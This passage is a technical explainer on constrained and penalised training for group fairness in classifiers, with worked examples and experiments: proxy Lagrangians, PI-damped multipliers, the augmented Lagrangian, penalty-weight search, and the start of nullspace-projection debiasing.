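The final classifier uses the first model 80% of the time, so its violation is 0.006, exactly what the swap would have gained. If no swap would have gained much, the final classifier cannot violate any constraint by much. Always putting all the weight on group g would have earned −0.03, which wrongly suggests that the classifier meets the constraint. Low external regret is therefore enough for the model player but not for the multiplier player.

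### Shrinking the mixture with a linear program

A mixture of thousands of networks would be useless in practice. Cotter and colleagues reduce it after training. They save T models along the way, measure the loss ℓ_t and the true violations v_{g,t} of each, and look for the best probabilities p_t:

minimise Σ p_t × ℓ_t, subject to Σ p_t × v_{g,t} ≤ ε for every group g, with every p_t ≥ 0 and Σ p_t = 1

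Both the objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. They set ε to the smallest value that leaves a solution. Suppose there is one constraint and three saved models:

| Model | Error rate | Violation | Equal mixture | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | +0.02 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 15% | −0.02 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
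| 3 | 16% | −0.01 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Result** | | | **15% error** | **14.5% error** |

Both mixtures comply, but the second is more accurate and needs only two models. With m constraints, the best mixture needs at most m + 1 models, because a corner solution of a linear program with T unknowns must satisfy T conditions exactly. One condition is that the probabilities sum to 1, and at most m are constraints at their limits. The remaining conditions, at least T − m − 1 of them, must be probabilities equal to zero, which leaves at most m + 1 models in the mixture.

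Only constraints at their limits add to the number of models needed. At most one of each pair of inequalities can be at its limit, so 81 models would always be enough for the 80 subgroups in the hate speech data. That is still a lot of networks to store, but the number is small with a handful of groups.

### What the guarantees assume

Let ε_θ be the model player's average external regret, ε_λ the multiplier player's average swap regret, and λ̄_0 the average weight on the loss. Cotter and colleagues prove two bounds for the mixture:

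violation of any true constraint ≤ ε_λ / λ̄_0

loss ≤ lowest loss of any model that meets the surrogate constraints + (ε_θ + ε_λ) / λ̄_0

The second bound is weaker than it looks because it compares the mixture with the best model that satisfies the surrogates, not the best one that satisfies the real limits. It guarantees no more than using surrogates for both players would. The argument for proxy constraints is that the real limits rule out fewer accurate models than the surrogates do, but only an experiment can show whether training finds those models.

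Both bounds are useless if λ̄_0 is close to zero. To rule this out, the proof requires at least one model that meets every surrogate constraint with some margin. It also requires both regrets to shrink, which is proved under the assumption that the loss and the surrogates are convex in the parameters. This assumption holds for linear models with a hinge loss but not for neural networks.

A longer follow-up, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness, Recall, Churn* (2018), assumes an oracle instead of convexity. The oracle is an idealised routine that finds a nearly optimal model for any set of weights, and no one has such a routine for neural networks. The follow-up's bound on the swap regret after T rounds is 2B√((m+1) ln(m+1)/T), where m is the number of constraints and B is the largest possible violation. For four constraints, 5,000 rounds and B =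 1, this is about 0.08. The bound on violations is this figure divided by λ̄_0, which is at most 1, so the theory allows violations of eight percentage points or more. In practice, Cotter and colleagues use ordinary stochastic gradient descent and hope that the saved models include enough good ones for the linear program.

### The Adult experiment

Cotter and colleagues tested the method on UCI Adult, a census dataset with 32,561 training examples and 16,281 test examples. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained linear models with one constraint for each of four overlapping groups (women, men, Black people and white people), requiring the group's TPR to be at least 95% of the overall TPR. Training ran for 5,000 steps on batches of 100 examples, and they saved a model every 50 steps, which gave 100 candidates. The group columns give each group's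 TPR as a percentage of the overall TPR on the test data:

| Method | Models | Test error | Women | Men | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Surrogates for both players | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 97.5% | 126% | 99.8% |
| Same, after shrinking | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Proxy constraints | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |
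| Same, after shrinking | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

With surrogates for both players, training overshot. The TPR for Black people went from 18% below the overall rate to 26% above it, and was still 11% above after shrinking. The constraint in this experiment sets only a lower limit, so it allowed the reversal. A performance-deviation constraint would have counted it as a violation.

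Proxy constraints brought the groups close to the 95% limit without raising the test error. The shrunk version with surrogates for both players had an error rate 1.3 percentage points higher, or roughly 210 more mistakes on the test set, but its wide margin kept every group above 95% on new data. The shrunk proxy version met the limit exactly in training, then fell slightly below it for women and Black people on new data.

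This is good evidence that an over-cautious surrogate can waste accuracy, but it comes from linear models, which the theory covers. The results for neural networks are less clear. *FairALM* (Lokhande, Akash et al., 2020) trained image classifiers to tell pairs of activities apart while limiting the TPR gap between men and women. On three of four pairs, a Lagrangian baseline and the proxy version had identical errors and gaps. On the fourth, assembling against hanging, the proxy version was much worse, with an error of 14.9% and a gap of 26.0 points, compared with 5.0% and 5.8 points for the baseline. Some of the datasets were small, so neither the ties nor the large difference is strong evidence.

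### When a random draw is unacceptable

A stochastic classifier can give different predictions for the same person each time it runs. Fairlearn, a library that builds such classifiers, may return different predictions for the same data unless the user fixes the random seed. A hospital may find it hard to explain to a patient that a different random draw would have flagged their scan.

In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) proved upper and lower bounds on how closely a deterministic classifier can imitate a stochastic one. A cruder option is to keep only the best saved model. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan rank the saved models by loss and by the size of each constraint violation, then choose the model whose worst rank is best. This is easy to implement, but it gives up the guarantee, and in a problem like the one-parameter example every saved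 model breaks a constraint.

### Noisy estimates from small batches

Networks normally train on small random batches, in which a rare group may hardly appear. Google's *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library* (2020) describes a toxic-comment classifier trained on data in which only 1.3% of comments mention a term related to sexuality. A random batch of 100 would contain one or two of these comments on average, and about a quarter of batches would contain none. The engineers wanted the false positive rates for four sensitive topics to be within 2%, but one or two comments are too few to check this. They therefore used a rebalanced dataset for the constraints and kept the original data for the loss.

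Cooper recommends larger batches, or measuring the constraints over a full pass through the data before updating the multipliers. The second option gives exact counts on the training data, but the multipliers react more slowly and the model's own updates are still noisy. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, trained a small neural network on Adult with limits on ten groups defined by race and gender, this time requiring equal rates of positive predictions. They updated the multipliers once per pass, using exact counts. The largest violation fell from 20% without constraints to about 1.7% and then stopped improving. The researchers suspect that different batches pull the model in conflicting directions.

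### Oscillating multipliers and how to damp them

Multipliers can swing up and down even when the measurements are exact. The basic rule accumulates violations, so a long period of violation leaves the multiplier large. It is still large when the model first meets the constraint, so the model overshoots. The multiplier then shrinks until the model violates the constraint again. Momentum, a standard way to speed up the training of the model itself, tends to make this worse. Sohrabi and colleagues explain that it can raise the multiplier faster just when the violation is shrinking.

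A smaller dual step size reduces the swings, but the model takes longer to satisfy the constraints. Cooper suggests starting with ten times the model's learning rate, divided by the number of constraints. Another approach resets a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint has slack, but a noisy measurement can trigger a reset by mistake.

Sohrabi and colleagues borrow a remedy from engineering, the proportional-integral (PI) controller, which thermostats and cruise controls use. It adds a term for the latest change in the violation:

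new λ_g = max(0, λ_g + η × current violation + κ × (current violation − previous violation))

When the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and works as a brake. The table applies both rules to the violations from the earlier example, with η = κ = 0.5. A real model would respond differently to the two sets of multipliers, but the brake is easy to see:

| Violation | λ_B, basic rule | λ_B, PI rule |
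|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 0.07 | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| −0.01 | 0.090 | 0.030 |

The extra term also amplifies noise, because it reacts to every change in the measurement. In the Adult test, the plain PI rule made the multipliers unstable. A version that smooths the violations over time settled faster than the basic rule and reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for the basic rule. Both ended with a violation of about 1.7%, so the smoothed version did not improve fairness.

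The augmented Lagrangian is a much older remedy, from 1969. It adds a quadratic penalty, so that a violated constraint contributes λ_g × v_g + (κ/2) × v_g² to the objective. The gradient of this expression is the gradient of v_g times (λ_g + κ × v_g). Here λ_g is the stored multiplier, while κ × v_g changes immediately with the current violation and disappears as the violation does.

The penalty also helps with the failure in the one-parameter example. At θ = 0.5 the loss −θ² has a second derivative of −2, and the penalty adds κ to it. For any κ above 2 the sum is positive, so θ = 0.5 becomes a local minimum that gradient descent can reach and stay at, with the first multiplier settling at 1. This gives a single compliant model that needs no random draws, although its loss of −0.25 is higher than the mixture's −1.

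Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that the two remedies are closely related. As long as no multiplier hits zero, the intermediate violations cancel when one adds up the PI rule's brake terms over many rounds, leaving κ times the current violation minus κ times the first one. The multiplier is then the basic rule's multiplier plus κ times the current violation, up to a constant that depends on the starting point. The augmented Lagrangian produces this same factor.

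The two methods match exactly only for equality constraints, which require a quantity to equal a target. Limits on TPR deviations are inequalities, so their multipliers cannot go below zero, and the two methods apply this cut-off at different points. For inequalities, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove a weaker result that, under standard conditions, both methods can settle at the same solutions, though they may take different paths there. The result still shows that the PI rule can reach local solutions that the basic rule cannot. It also means engineers can tune κ using the augmented Lagrangian's established schedules, which raise it gradually. A larger κ damps oscillations and makes more solutions reachable, but too large a value slows training.

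The result holds only when each multiplier update follows a single gradient step on the model. When the model takes several steps between updates, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian. The proofs also assume that the constraints are smooth and that both players use the same ones. This excludes proxy constraints, where one player uses the surrogate and the other uses the true count.

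The augmented Lagrangian has had encouraging but modest results in fair image classification. Lokhande and colleagues' variant trained more steadily than a quadratic penalty alone when predicting labels for celebrity photographs. Its TPR gap was zero on each of the four pairs of activities, but its error was higher than the Lagrangian baseline's on three.

### Available software

Google Research's *TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO)* (2019) implements the proxy-Lagrangian method. Users write a limit on a rate as a short formula, and by default the library uses a hinge to update the model and true counts to evaluate the constraint. It also includes the shrinking step and the ranking rule for choosing a single model. Its documentation recommends building a separate dataset for a group that makes up a tiny share of the data. TFCO remains the most direct way to reproduce the Adult experiment,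 but its public code shows no changes after July 2021.

Cooper, the library by Gallego-Posada and colleagues, works with PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework. It supports proxy constraints, the augmented Lagrangian and the smoothed PI rule. The constraints usually add negligible computation, because they and the loss can share one pass through the network. According to its documentation, Cooper does not support PyTorch's standard method of spreading training over several processors, which is a serious limitation for large models. The latest release on PyPI, the Python package index, dates from April 2025.

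Fairlearn uses the reduction approach of Agarwal and colleagues, so it needs no gradient of the constraint. It retrains the classifier for up to 50 rounds by default and works with any classifier that accepts example weights. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide lists TPR parity among the supported criteria. Repeated retraining takes little compute for a model on tabular data but a lot for a large network. Fairlearn is the most actively maintained of the three, with version 0.14.0 released in June 2026, according to the piwheels package listing *fairlearn*.

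## Fixed penalties or learned multipliers: setting the strength

A fixed penalty needs no multipliers, saved models or damping. The engineer picks a weight c before training and minimises

ℓ(θ) + c × unfairness(θ)

where "unfairness" can be any smooth measure of the gaps between groups. This is the Lagrangian with the multiplier frozen at c. The tolerance ν has dropped out, because subtracting the constant c × ν would not change which model has the lowest total. The engineer therefore decides how much a gap costs, but not how large it may be.

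### The case for a fixed penalty

Ramirez and colleagues oppose fixed penalties for hard requirements, but they fairly explain why engineers like them. A fixed penalty gives a single loss to minimise, so the usual optimisers and learning-rate schedules work unchanged. Each training step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one. In many applications, moderate tuning gives an acceptable balance between accuracy and fairness.

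The penalty also has theoretical support when the problem is convex. If c equals the constraint's final multiplier, the constrained solution then minimises the penalised loss too, so the two approaches differ only in how they find c.

The best argument for a penalty is that it suits a company that wants smaller gaps but has no threshold at which a gap becomes unacceptable. A limit of 0.05 would treat a deviation of 0.051 as a failure and one of 0.049 as a success, although nobody cares about the difference. With a penalty, every reduction in the gap justifies giving up some accuracy, which is closer to what the company wants.

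### A penalty for equal opportunity

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, built a penalty for equal true positive rates (TPRs). They start from cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which charges −log p for each example, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. L is the average loss over all examples, L_y is the average over examples whose true class is y, and L_{y,a} is the average over members of group a within that class. Training minimises

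L + λ × Σ_y Σ_a |L_{y,a} − L_y|

Here λ is a fixed penalty weight. The sum covers every class, so with binary labels it penalises gaps among negatives as well as positives. This makes the penalty closer to equalised odds than to equal opportunity in the narrow sense.

With two groups, the penalty is simpler than it looks. In the running example, as with the TPRs, group A's deviation is 0.2 times the gap between the two groups' average losses on positives, L_A and L_B, and group B's is 0.8 times the gap. Together they add up to exactly the gap. While group B has the higher loss, the penalty on positives is therefore λ(L_B − L_A), and the positives' total contribution to the objective is

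(200/3,000 + λ) × L_B + (800/3,000 − λ) × L_A

Dividing each coefficient by the group's share of the 3,000 examples gives the weight on a single example:

| λ | Positive in group B: 1 + 15λ | Positive in group A: 1 − 3.75λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 5.50 | −0.13 |

The penalty thus reweights the groups, much as a multiplier does, and the shift reverses if group A becomes the worse-served group. But the size of the shift is fixed, so group B's positives get the extra 15λ whether the loss gap is 0.5 or 0.005. A multiplier, by contrast, would fall once the group was within its limit.

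The penalty raises one group's weight and lowers the other's, so Shen and colleagues tested each half separately, retuning λ each time. One task was to predict a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography. Ordinary training gave a TPR gap between men and women of 16.7 points (the root mean square over occupations), and the full penalty reduced it to 12.8. Raising only the worse-served group's weight reduced it further, to 9.0. Lowering only the better-served group's weight increased the gap to 19.2 and cut the macro F1 score, which counts every occupation equally, from 76 to 53. On a second task, classifying the sentiment of tweets, the full penalty gave the smallest gap. The version that only raises weights is worth trying when many classes are rare.

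The best λ was 0.5 for the tweets and 0.01 for the biographies. Much of this fifty-fold difference comes from the number of combinations of class and group in each dataset. The tweets have four, which hold 25% of the data on average, while the biographies have 56, which hold 1.8% on average. Because λ is added to a combination's share of the loss, its size relative to that share matters. The best λ was twice the average share for the tweets and about half of it for the biographies, a less than fourfold difference. A multiple of the average share is therefore a better starting point on a new dataset than the old λ, though it still needs tuning.

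### When equal losses mean equal true positive rates

The penalty acts on losses, but the goal is equal TPRs. The average loss on a group's positives is the average of −log p, where p is the predicted probability of a positive. Shen and colleagues treat this as an approximation of −log TPR. The difference between the two groups' losses is then

L_B − L_A ≈ log(TPR_A / TPR_B)

which is zero when the TPRs are equal. At 0.90 and 0.70 it is about 0.25. The penalty therefore behaves more like a limit on the ratio of the rates than on their difference. TPRs of 0.30 and 0.10 are also 0.20 apart, but their log ratio is 1.10, more than four times as large.

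The approximation can fail because a TPR depends only on whether each probability is above the decision threshold. Here are three invented groups of positives, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Predicted probabilities | Average loss | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| All 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.364 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The first two groups have equal TPRs but very different losses, so the penalty would push the model to close a TPR gap that does not exist. The last two have equal losses, so the penalty would do nothing about their 50-point TPR gap. Real groups are rarely this extreme, but an engineer who trains on losses still has to measure the TPRs.

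### A problem that no fixed weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues first object that, outside convex problems, the right weight may not exist. In their example, the task is to choose a parameter x between 0 and π/2 that minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest x the limit allows, x = arcsin ε.

The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative, so the curve is a dome and its lowest point is always at one end. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. For a limit of 0.5, the possible outcomes are:

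| | x | cos x | sin x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best compliant answer | 0.524 | 0.866 | 0.5 |
| Penalty with c below 1 | 1.571 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty with c above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At c = 1 the two ends tie. Even the constraint's true multiplier, 0.577 here, fails as a fixed weight because weights below 1 lead to x = π/2. In a fairness problem with this shape, raising the penalty weight would make the gap jump from far too large to needlessly small, and no weight would produce a gap in between. Ramirez and colleagues point out that an engineer cannot easily check for this shape in advance, because that requires knowing the trade-off curve near the limit.

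The basic multiplier rule fails on this problem too, either oscillating around the answer or stopping at one end. Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8, but only with a strongly damped proportional-integral (PI) update. The example therefore supports damped multipliers rather than multipliers in general.

It also does not rule out every fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit. Adding 5 × (sin x − 0.5)² to the loss whenever sin x is above 0.5 puts the minimum at sin x ≈ 0.57, slightly above the limit. A fairness engineer could likewise penalise only the part of each deviation above ν. This puts the tolerance back into the loss and keeps the simplicity of a penalty, although the result will usually break the limit slightly.

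### The cost of finding the weight

A suitable penalty weight often exists, but finding it can take many training runs. The weight has no natural scale, its effect on the gap is hard to predict, and a value that works for one model may fail for another. With several constraints, the engineer must choose all the weights together.

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the search with a network that had to switch off at least half of its parameters. They began with penalty weights of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the parameters active. After five rounds of bisection, or seven training runs in total, they reached a weight of 0.221, which left 50.5% active. They argue that overshooting the target harms performance, but training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, so this experiment shows only how many training runs the search can take.

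Their second experiment compares the two approaches directly. The data are 400 points in two equal classes, and the model is a linear classifier. Without intervention, its average predicted probability of class 0 is 50%, and the constraint requires at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as penalty weights and then as dual step sizes. A selection of the results:

| Value | As penalty weight: average probability | Accuracy | As dual step size: average probability | Accuracy |
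|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

None of the 20 penalty weights met the target exactly. The 14 smallest fell short, and the six largest overshot. The nearest compliant model had an accuracy of 74%, ten points below the constrained one. All but the five smallest of the 20 dual step sizes reached the target. Each penalty weight defines a different problem with a different solution, whereas the dual step size affects how quickly training reaches the solution, so a wide range of step sizes leads to the same model.

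Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer grid may well contain a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier settled at 1.83, and a few rounds of bisection would probably get close to it. The experiment therefore shows that penalties take more runs to tune, not that they cannot work. The extra runs matter much more for a model that trains for a week than for one that trains in five seconds.

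The extra work within each run is small. In the same experiment, the median time rose from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds, or about 5%. In the parameter-reduction experiment, it rose from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes, or just under 2%. Both increases are about the size of the normal variation between runs.

### Five objections to constraints

Ramirez and colleagues answer five objections to their position. They grant the first, that a penalty suits a preference better, so an engineer should first ask whether limiting the gap is a preference or a requirement. The second is that penalties are practical, and they reply that the Lagrangian approach keeps most of the same training pipeline. The third is that a tuned penalty is often good enough, and they reply that an acceptable balance is not the same as meeting a requirement. This holds if compliance is the goal, but a tuned penalty can also comply, and an engineer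 can check that it does.

The fourth objection is that constrained problems are hard to solve, because of noisy measurements, oscillation and the extra tuning needed to damp it. Ramirez and colleagues reply that the penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that a penalty only shifts the difficulty to choosing the weight. This is only partly convincing, because learned multipliers keep changing the objective during training and a fixed weight does not. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they call for constrained methods that need little tuning, since current ones often fall short.

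The last objection is that a model may meet its limits on the training data but break them on new data. The reply is that penalties have the same weakness.

### A benchmark on census data

Kliachkin and colleagues tested both approaches on US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They limit differences in average loss between groups, because losses have useful gradients. They found no existing algorithm with a convergence guarantee for neural networks with noisy inequality constraints, so they compared four that come close:

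- **ALM** is the augmented Lagrangian method.
- **SSL-ALM** adds a smoothing term that keeps the parameters near a moving average of their recent values.
- **Switching Subgradient** has no multipliers. It takes a step to reduce the violation when a batch breaks the limit, and a step to reduce the loss otherwise.
- **Stochastic Ghost** solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss and respects an approximate version of the constraints.

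The first test used data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma, whom the researchers divided into white and non-white. They removed race from the inputs and trained a small network with two hidden layers, allowing a loss difference of at most 0.005. The baselines were ordinary training and training with the Fairret library's penalty on differences in accuracy between groups.

The table gives averages over ten runs on test data. The first fairness column measures differences in how often the model predicts a high income, as in demographic parity. The second measures differences in true and false positive rates, as in equalised odds. The third measures differences in how often a given prediction is correct. Zero is best in every column:

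| Method | Positive predictions | True and false positive rates | Reliability of predictions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 | 20.9% |
| Fairret penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 21.1% |
| ALM | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 | 24.4% |
| SSL-ALM | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 | 22.3% |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 | 21.2% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.057 | 23.9% |

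SSL-ALM had the best overall result. It reduced the differences in true and false positive rates by about 30% compared with ordinary training, and its error was 1.4 percentage points higher. The error varied by about that much between runs, so the true increase is uncertain. ALM's value of 0.221 is an outlier. It was 0.057 on the training data, and no other method's value changed nearly as much.

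Switching Subgradient stayed closest to the loss limit during training, but its true and false positive rates differed more between groups than those of ordinary training. This is probably because its predicted probabilities clustered near 0.5. Such predictions give similar losses in both groups, but the resulting yes-or-no decisions can still be just as unequal.

The comparison with the Fairret penalty is imperfect because the penalty targets accuracy differences while the constraints limit loss differences, and because the researchers chose the penalty's weight mainly for compliance. On validation data, weights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gave losses of 0.406, 0.406, 0.421, 0.539 and 0.676. An untrained network has a loss of about 0.7, so with a weight of 4 the model had learned almost nothing. A weight of 1 halved the violation, from 0.020 to 0.010, without raising the loss. The chosen weight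 of 3 reduced the violation to 0.004 but raised the loss to 0.539.

The second test is a fairer comparison. It used data from Virginia and divided people into five groups by marital status. The constrained methods kept each group's loss within 0.05 of the average of the five group losses, and the penalty was λ times the sum of the same deviations. With ordinary training, three groups broke the limit: widowed, divorced and never-married people. These are the validation results from the tuning runs, where the violation is the amount by which the worst group exceeds the limit:

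| Method and setting | Loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0 | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
| SSL-ALM, four combinations of step sizes | 0.530 to 0.542 | 0.000 |

All four SSL-ALM settings met the limit, with nearly the same loss. The penalty was much more sensitive to its weight, λ. At 0.3 it clearly violated the limit, and at 0.5 its loss was needlessly high. But at its best weight, it came within 0.001 of complying, with a lower loss than any SSL-ALM setting. On test data, the penalised model eventually broke the limit for divorced people, while the three constrained methods in this test stayed within the limits. Kliachkin and colleagues judge the penalty and the constrained methods comparable in overall performance.

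They also conclude that constrained algorithms, particularly SSL-ALM, are less sensitive to their settings. Their tables support this for SSL-ALM but not for the others. In the Oklahoma test, doubling Switching Subgradient's constraint step size from 0.025 to 0.05 raised its loss from 0.469 to 0.626. Stochastic Ghost's losses ranged from 0.467 to 0.639, and it had the most parameters to tune. The benchmark is therefore good evidence for augmented Lagrangian methods on small networks, but weak evidence for constrained algorithms as a class. The researchers ran everything on a laptop, with tuning runs of 30 or 60 seconds.

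### Searching for the weight automatically

A program can also search for the penalty weight λ, which lets an engineer set a limit on the gap without using multipliers that change during training. *OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this for any classifier that accepts example weights. The user specifies the groups, the rate to compare and the largest allowed difference. The system turns these into example weights, trains a classifier, measures the difference and adjusts λ. For equal TPRs, its weights in the running example are 1 + 15λ for group B's positives and 1 − 3.75λ for group A's, the same as in Shen and colleagues' loss.

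The search works because the gap moves in only one direction as λ grows. Let A be accuracy and D be group B's TPR minus group A's, which starts at −0.20. Each run maximises A + λD. Take two weights λ₁ < λ₂ and the best model for each. Neither model can be beaten at its own weight, so:

A₁ + λ₁D₁ ≥ A₂ + λ₁D₂

A₂ + λ₂D₂ ≥ A₁ + λ₂D₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(D₂ − D₁) ≥ 0, so D₂ is at least as large as D₁. For positive weights, accuracy can only fall or stay the same as λ grows. The smallest weight that complies is therefore also the most accurate one that does. The search has three steps:

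1. Train with λ = 0, and stop if the difference is already within the limit.
2. Train with λ = 1, and keep doubling λ until the model complies.
3. Bisect between a weight that fails and one that complies until they are less than 0.0001 apart.

If the model trained with λ = 1 meets the limit, this takes about 16 training runs, which is little compute for logistic regression but a lot for a large network. In the running example, λ = 1 would also give group A's positives a weight of −2.75, which most software would reject, so a smaller starting value makes sense.

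The argument does not need convexity, but it assumes that every run finds the best model for its weight, which neural network training rarely does. It also does not guarantee that the gap changes smoothly with the weight. On the cosine example, such a search would converge to c = 1 and return x = 0, which meets the limit but gives up far more than necessary.

With several constraints, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly pick the one with the largest violation and tune its weight while holding the others fixed. This took two rounds for two constraints on a dataset about reoffending. They cannot prove that the procedure always converges, because closing one gap can reopen another, so they stop after five rounds per constraint. Three groups have three pairwise constraints, which allows up to 15 searches of a dozen or more training runs each. Learned multipliers adjust all the weights within one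 training run, so their advantage grows with the number of groups.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with four kinds of classifier on four datasets, limiting the difference in positive prediction rates to 0.03. Test accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

### Setting each parameter

The parameters differ in whether they define the problem or only help to solve it:

| Parameter | What it controls | How to set it |
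|---|---|---|
| Tolerance ν | Largest deviation allowed | From the requirement, before training |
| Group weight γ_g | Strictness for one group relative to others | At 1, unless there is a reason to protect a group more |
| Penalty weight | Accuracy given up to reduce a gap | Coarse grid in powers of ten, then bisection |
| Dual step size η | Speed of the multipliers | Coarse grid; several values should give the same result |
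| Multiplier bound | Greatest pressure that one constraint can exert | Well above the value where the multiplier settles |
| Number of iterations | Time for the model and multipliers to settle | Until both the violations and the multipliers stop changing |

The tolerance should be set first, because it determines what the model must achieve. It should also be large enough to check. Group B's TPR has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so nobody could confirm from that sample that the group is within a tolerance of 0.01. An organisation that is unsure which tolerance to choose can train with several and compare the resulting accuracies.

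A group weight also makes the penalty on its group change faster, by a factor of roughly the square of the weight. Dividing the group's dual step size by that square cancels the effect.

The dual step size and the number of iterations should be set together, because each update can raise a multiplier by at most the step size times the violation. In the 20-value experiment, the initial violation was 0.20 and there were 10,000 updates. A step size of 0.0001 could therefore raise the multiplier to about 0.20 at most, and it did end at 0.20, far below the required 1.83. With a step size of 0.00215, the maximum was 4.3, and training reached the target. The same calculation is useful before any long run, especially if the multipliers change only once per pass through the data. If a multiplier is still rising when training ends, the engineer should increase the step size or train for longer. If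 it keeps swinging, a smaller step size or damping should help.

A bound on the multipliers keeps them from growing indefinitely. In the running example, a cap of 1/3 on group B's multiplier would stop group A's positives from getting negative weights. But a multiplier that stays at its cap becomes a fixed penalty, and the model may never meet the limit. The SSL-ALM implementation by Kliachkin and colleagues instead resets the multipliers to zero when their combined size reaches a preset bound, which was 10 in the Oklahoma test. If that bound is too low, the resets repeatedly erase what training has learned about the constraints.

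The number of iterations also affects which saved model the engineer should keep. Multipliers usually start at zero, so the constraints have little effect on early models, which may therefore be the most accurate. Stopping when validation accuracy peaks can select a model from before the constraints took effect. It is better to keep the most accurate saved model that meets every limit on validation data. Kliachkin and colleagues compared settings by averaging the last 20 saved models over five runs, which reduces the influence of a single lucky model.

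### Choosing a model with a performance budget

A penalty sets no limit to check a model against, so its users need another rule for choosing among trained models. One option is for the organisation to set a performance budget, the amount of accuracy it will give up, and choose the fairest model within it. Shen and colleagues used a loose version of this. They found the best accuracy each method could achieve, then chose settings that reduced the gap while staying as close to that accuracy as possible. They noted that the field had no standard procedure for this choice.

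The Oklahoma results show how a budget works. The lowest error was 20.9%. With a budget of one percentage point above that, the model with the Fairret penalty has the smallest differences in true and false positive rates, at 0.141. A budget of two points also allows SSL-ALM, which has smaller differences, at 0.108. A budget of four points allows every method, but SSL-ALM is still the fairest by this measure.

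The engineer should make this choice on validation data and keep the test data for the final check. The budget should be larger than the variation between runs. In the Oklahoma test, a single method's error typically varied by one or two points, so an engineer who applied a one-point budget to single runs could pick a different method each time.

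## Removing group information from representations after training

Constraints and penalties both change how a classifier trains. Representation debiasing leaves the trained network alone and edits the vectors it produces.

An encoder, which is all of the network except its last layer, produces these vectors. The last layer is linear, meaning it computes a score as a weighted sum of a vector's numbers. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, argue that if no linear classifier can predict group membership from these vectors, the last layer can't either, so it cannot use group membership in its decisions.

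Removing group information after training also takes little computation, because the engineer refits only the final layer. Subramanian and colleagues point out that it may be the only option when nobody can retrain the model. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that many of these methods need no task labels, so one set of cleaned vectors can serve many applications. A hospital could clean the output of its X-ray encoder once and then fit separate classifiers for pneumonia and fractures, whereas constrained training would require new limits and a new training run for each.

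An older approach is to train the encoder against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the group from the vectors. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues tested this on the online biographies in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022). By the end of training, the adversaries did little better than chance, but new classifiers trained on the finished vectors still identified gender with over 99% accuracy.

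### Iterative nullspace projection

The best-known method that works after training is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020. A linear classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. With two groups, INLP has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group from the vectors. Scale its weights to length 1 and call them w, so that w·x is the group score of a vector x.
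2. Replace each vector x with x − (w·x)w. Every vector now has a group score of zero, so this classifier is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project again. Stop after a set number of rounds, or when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.
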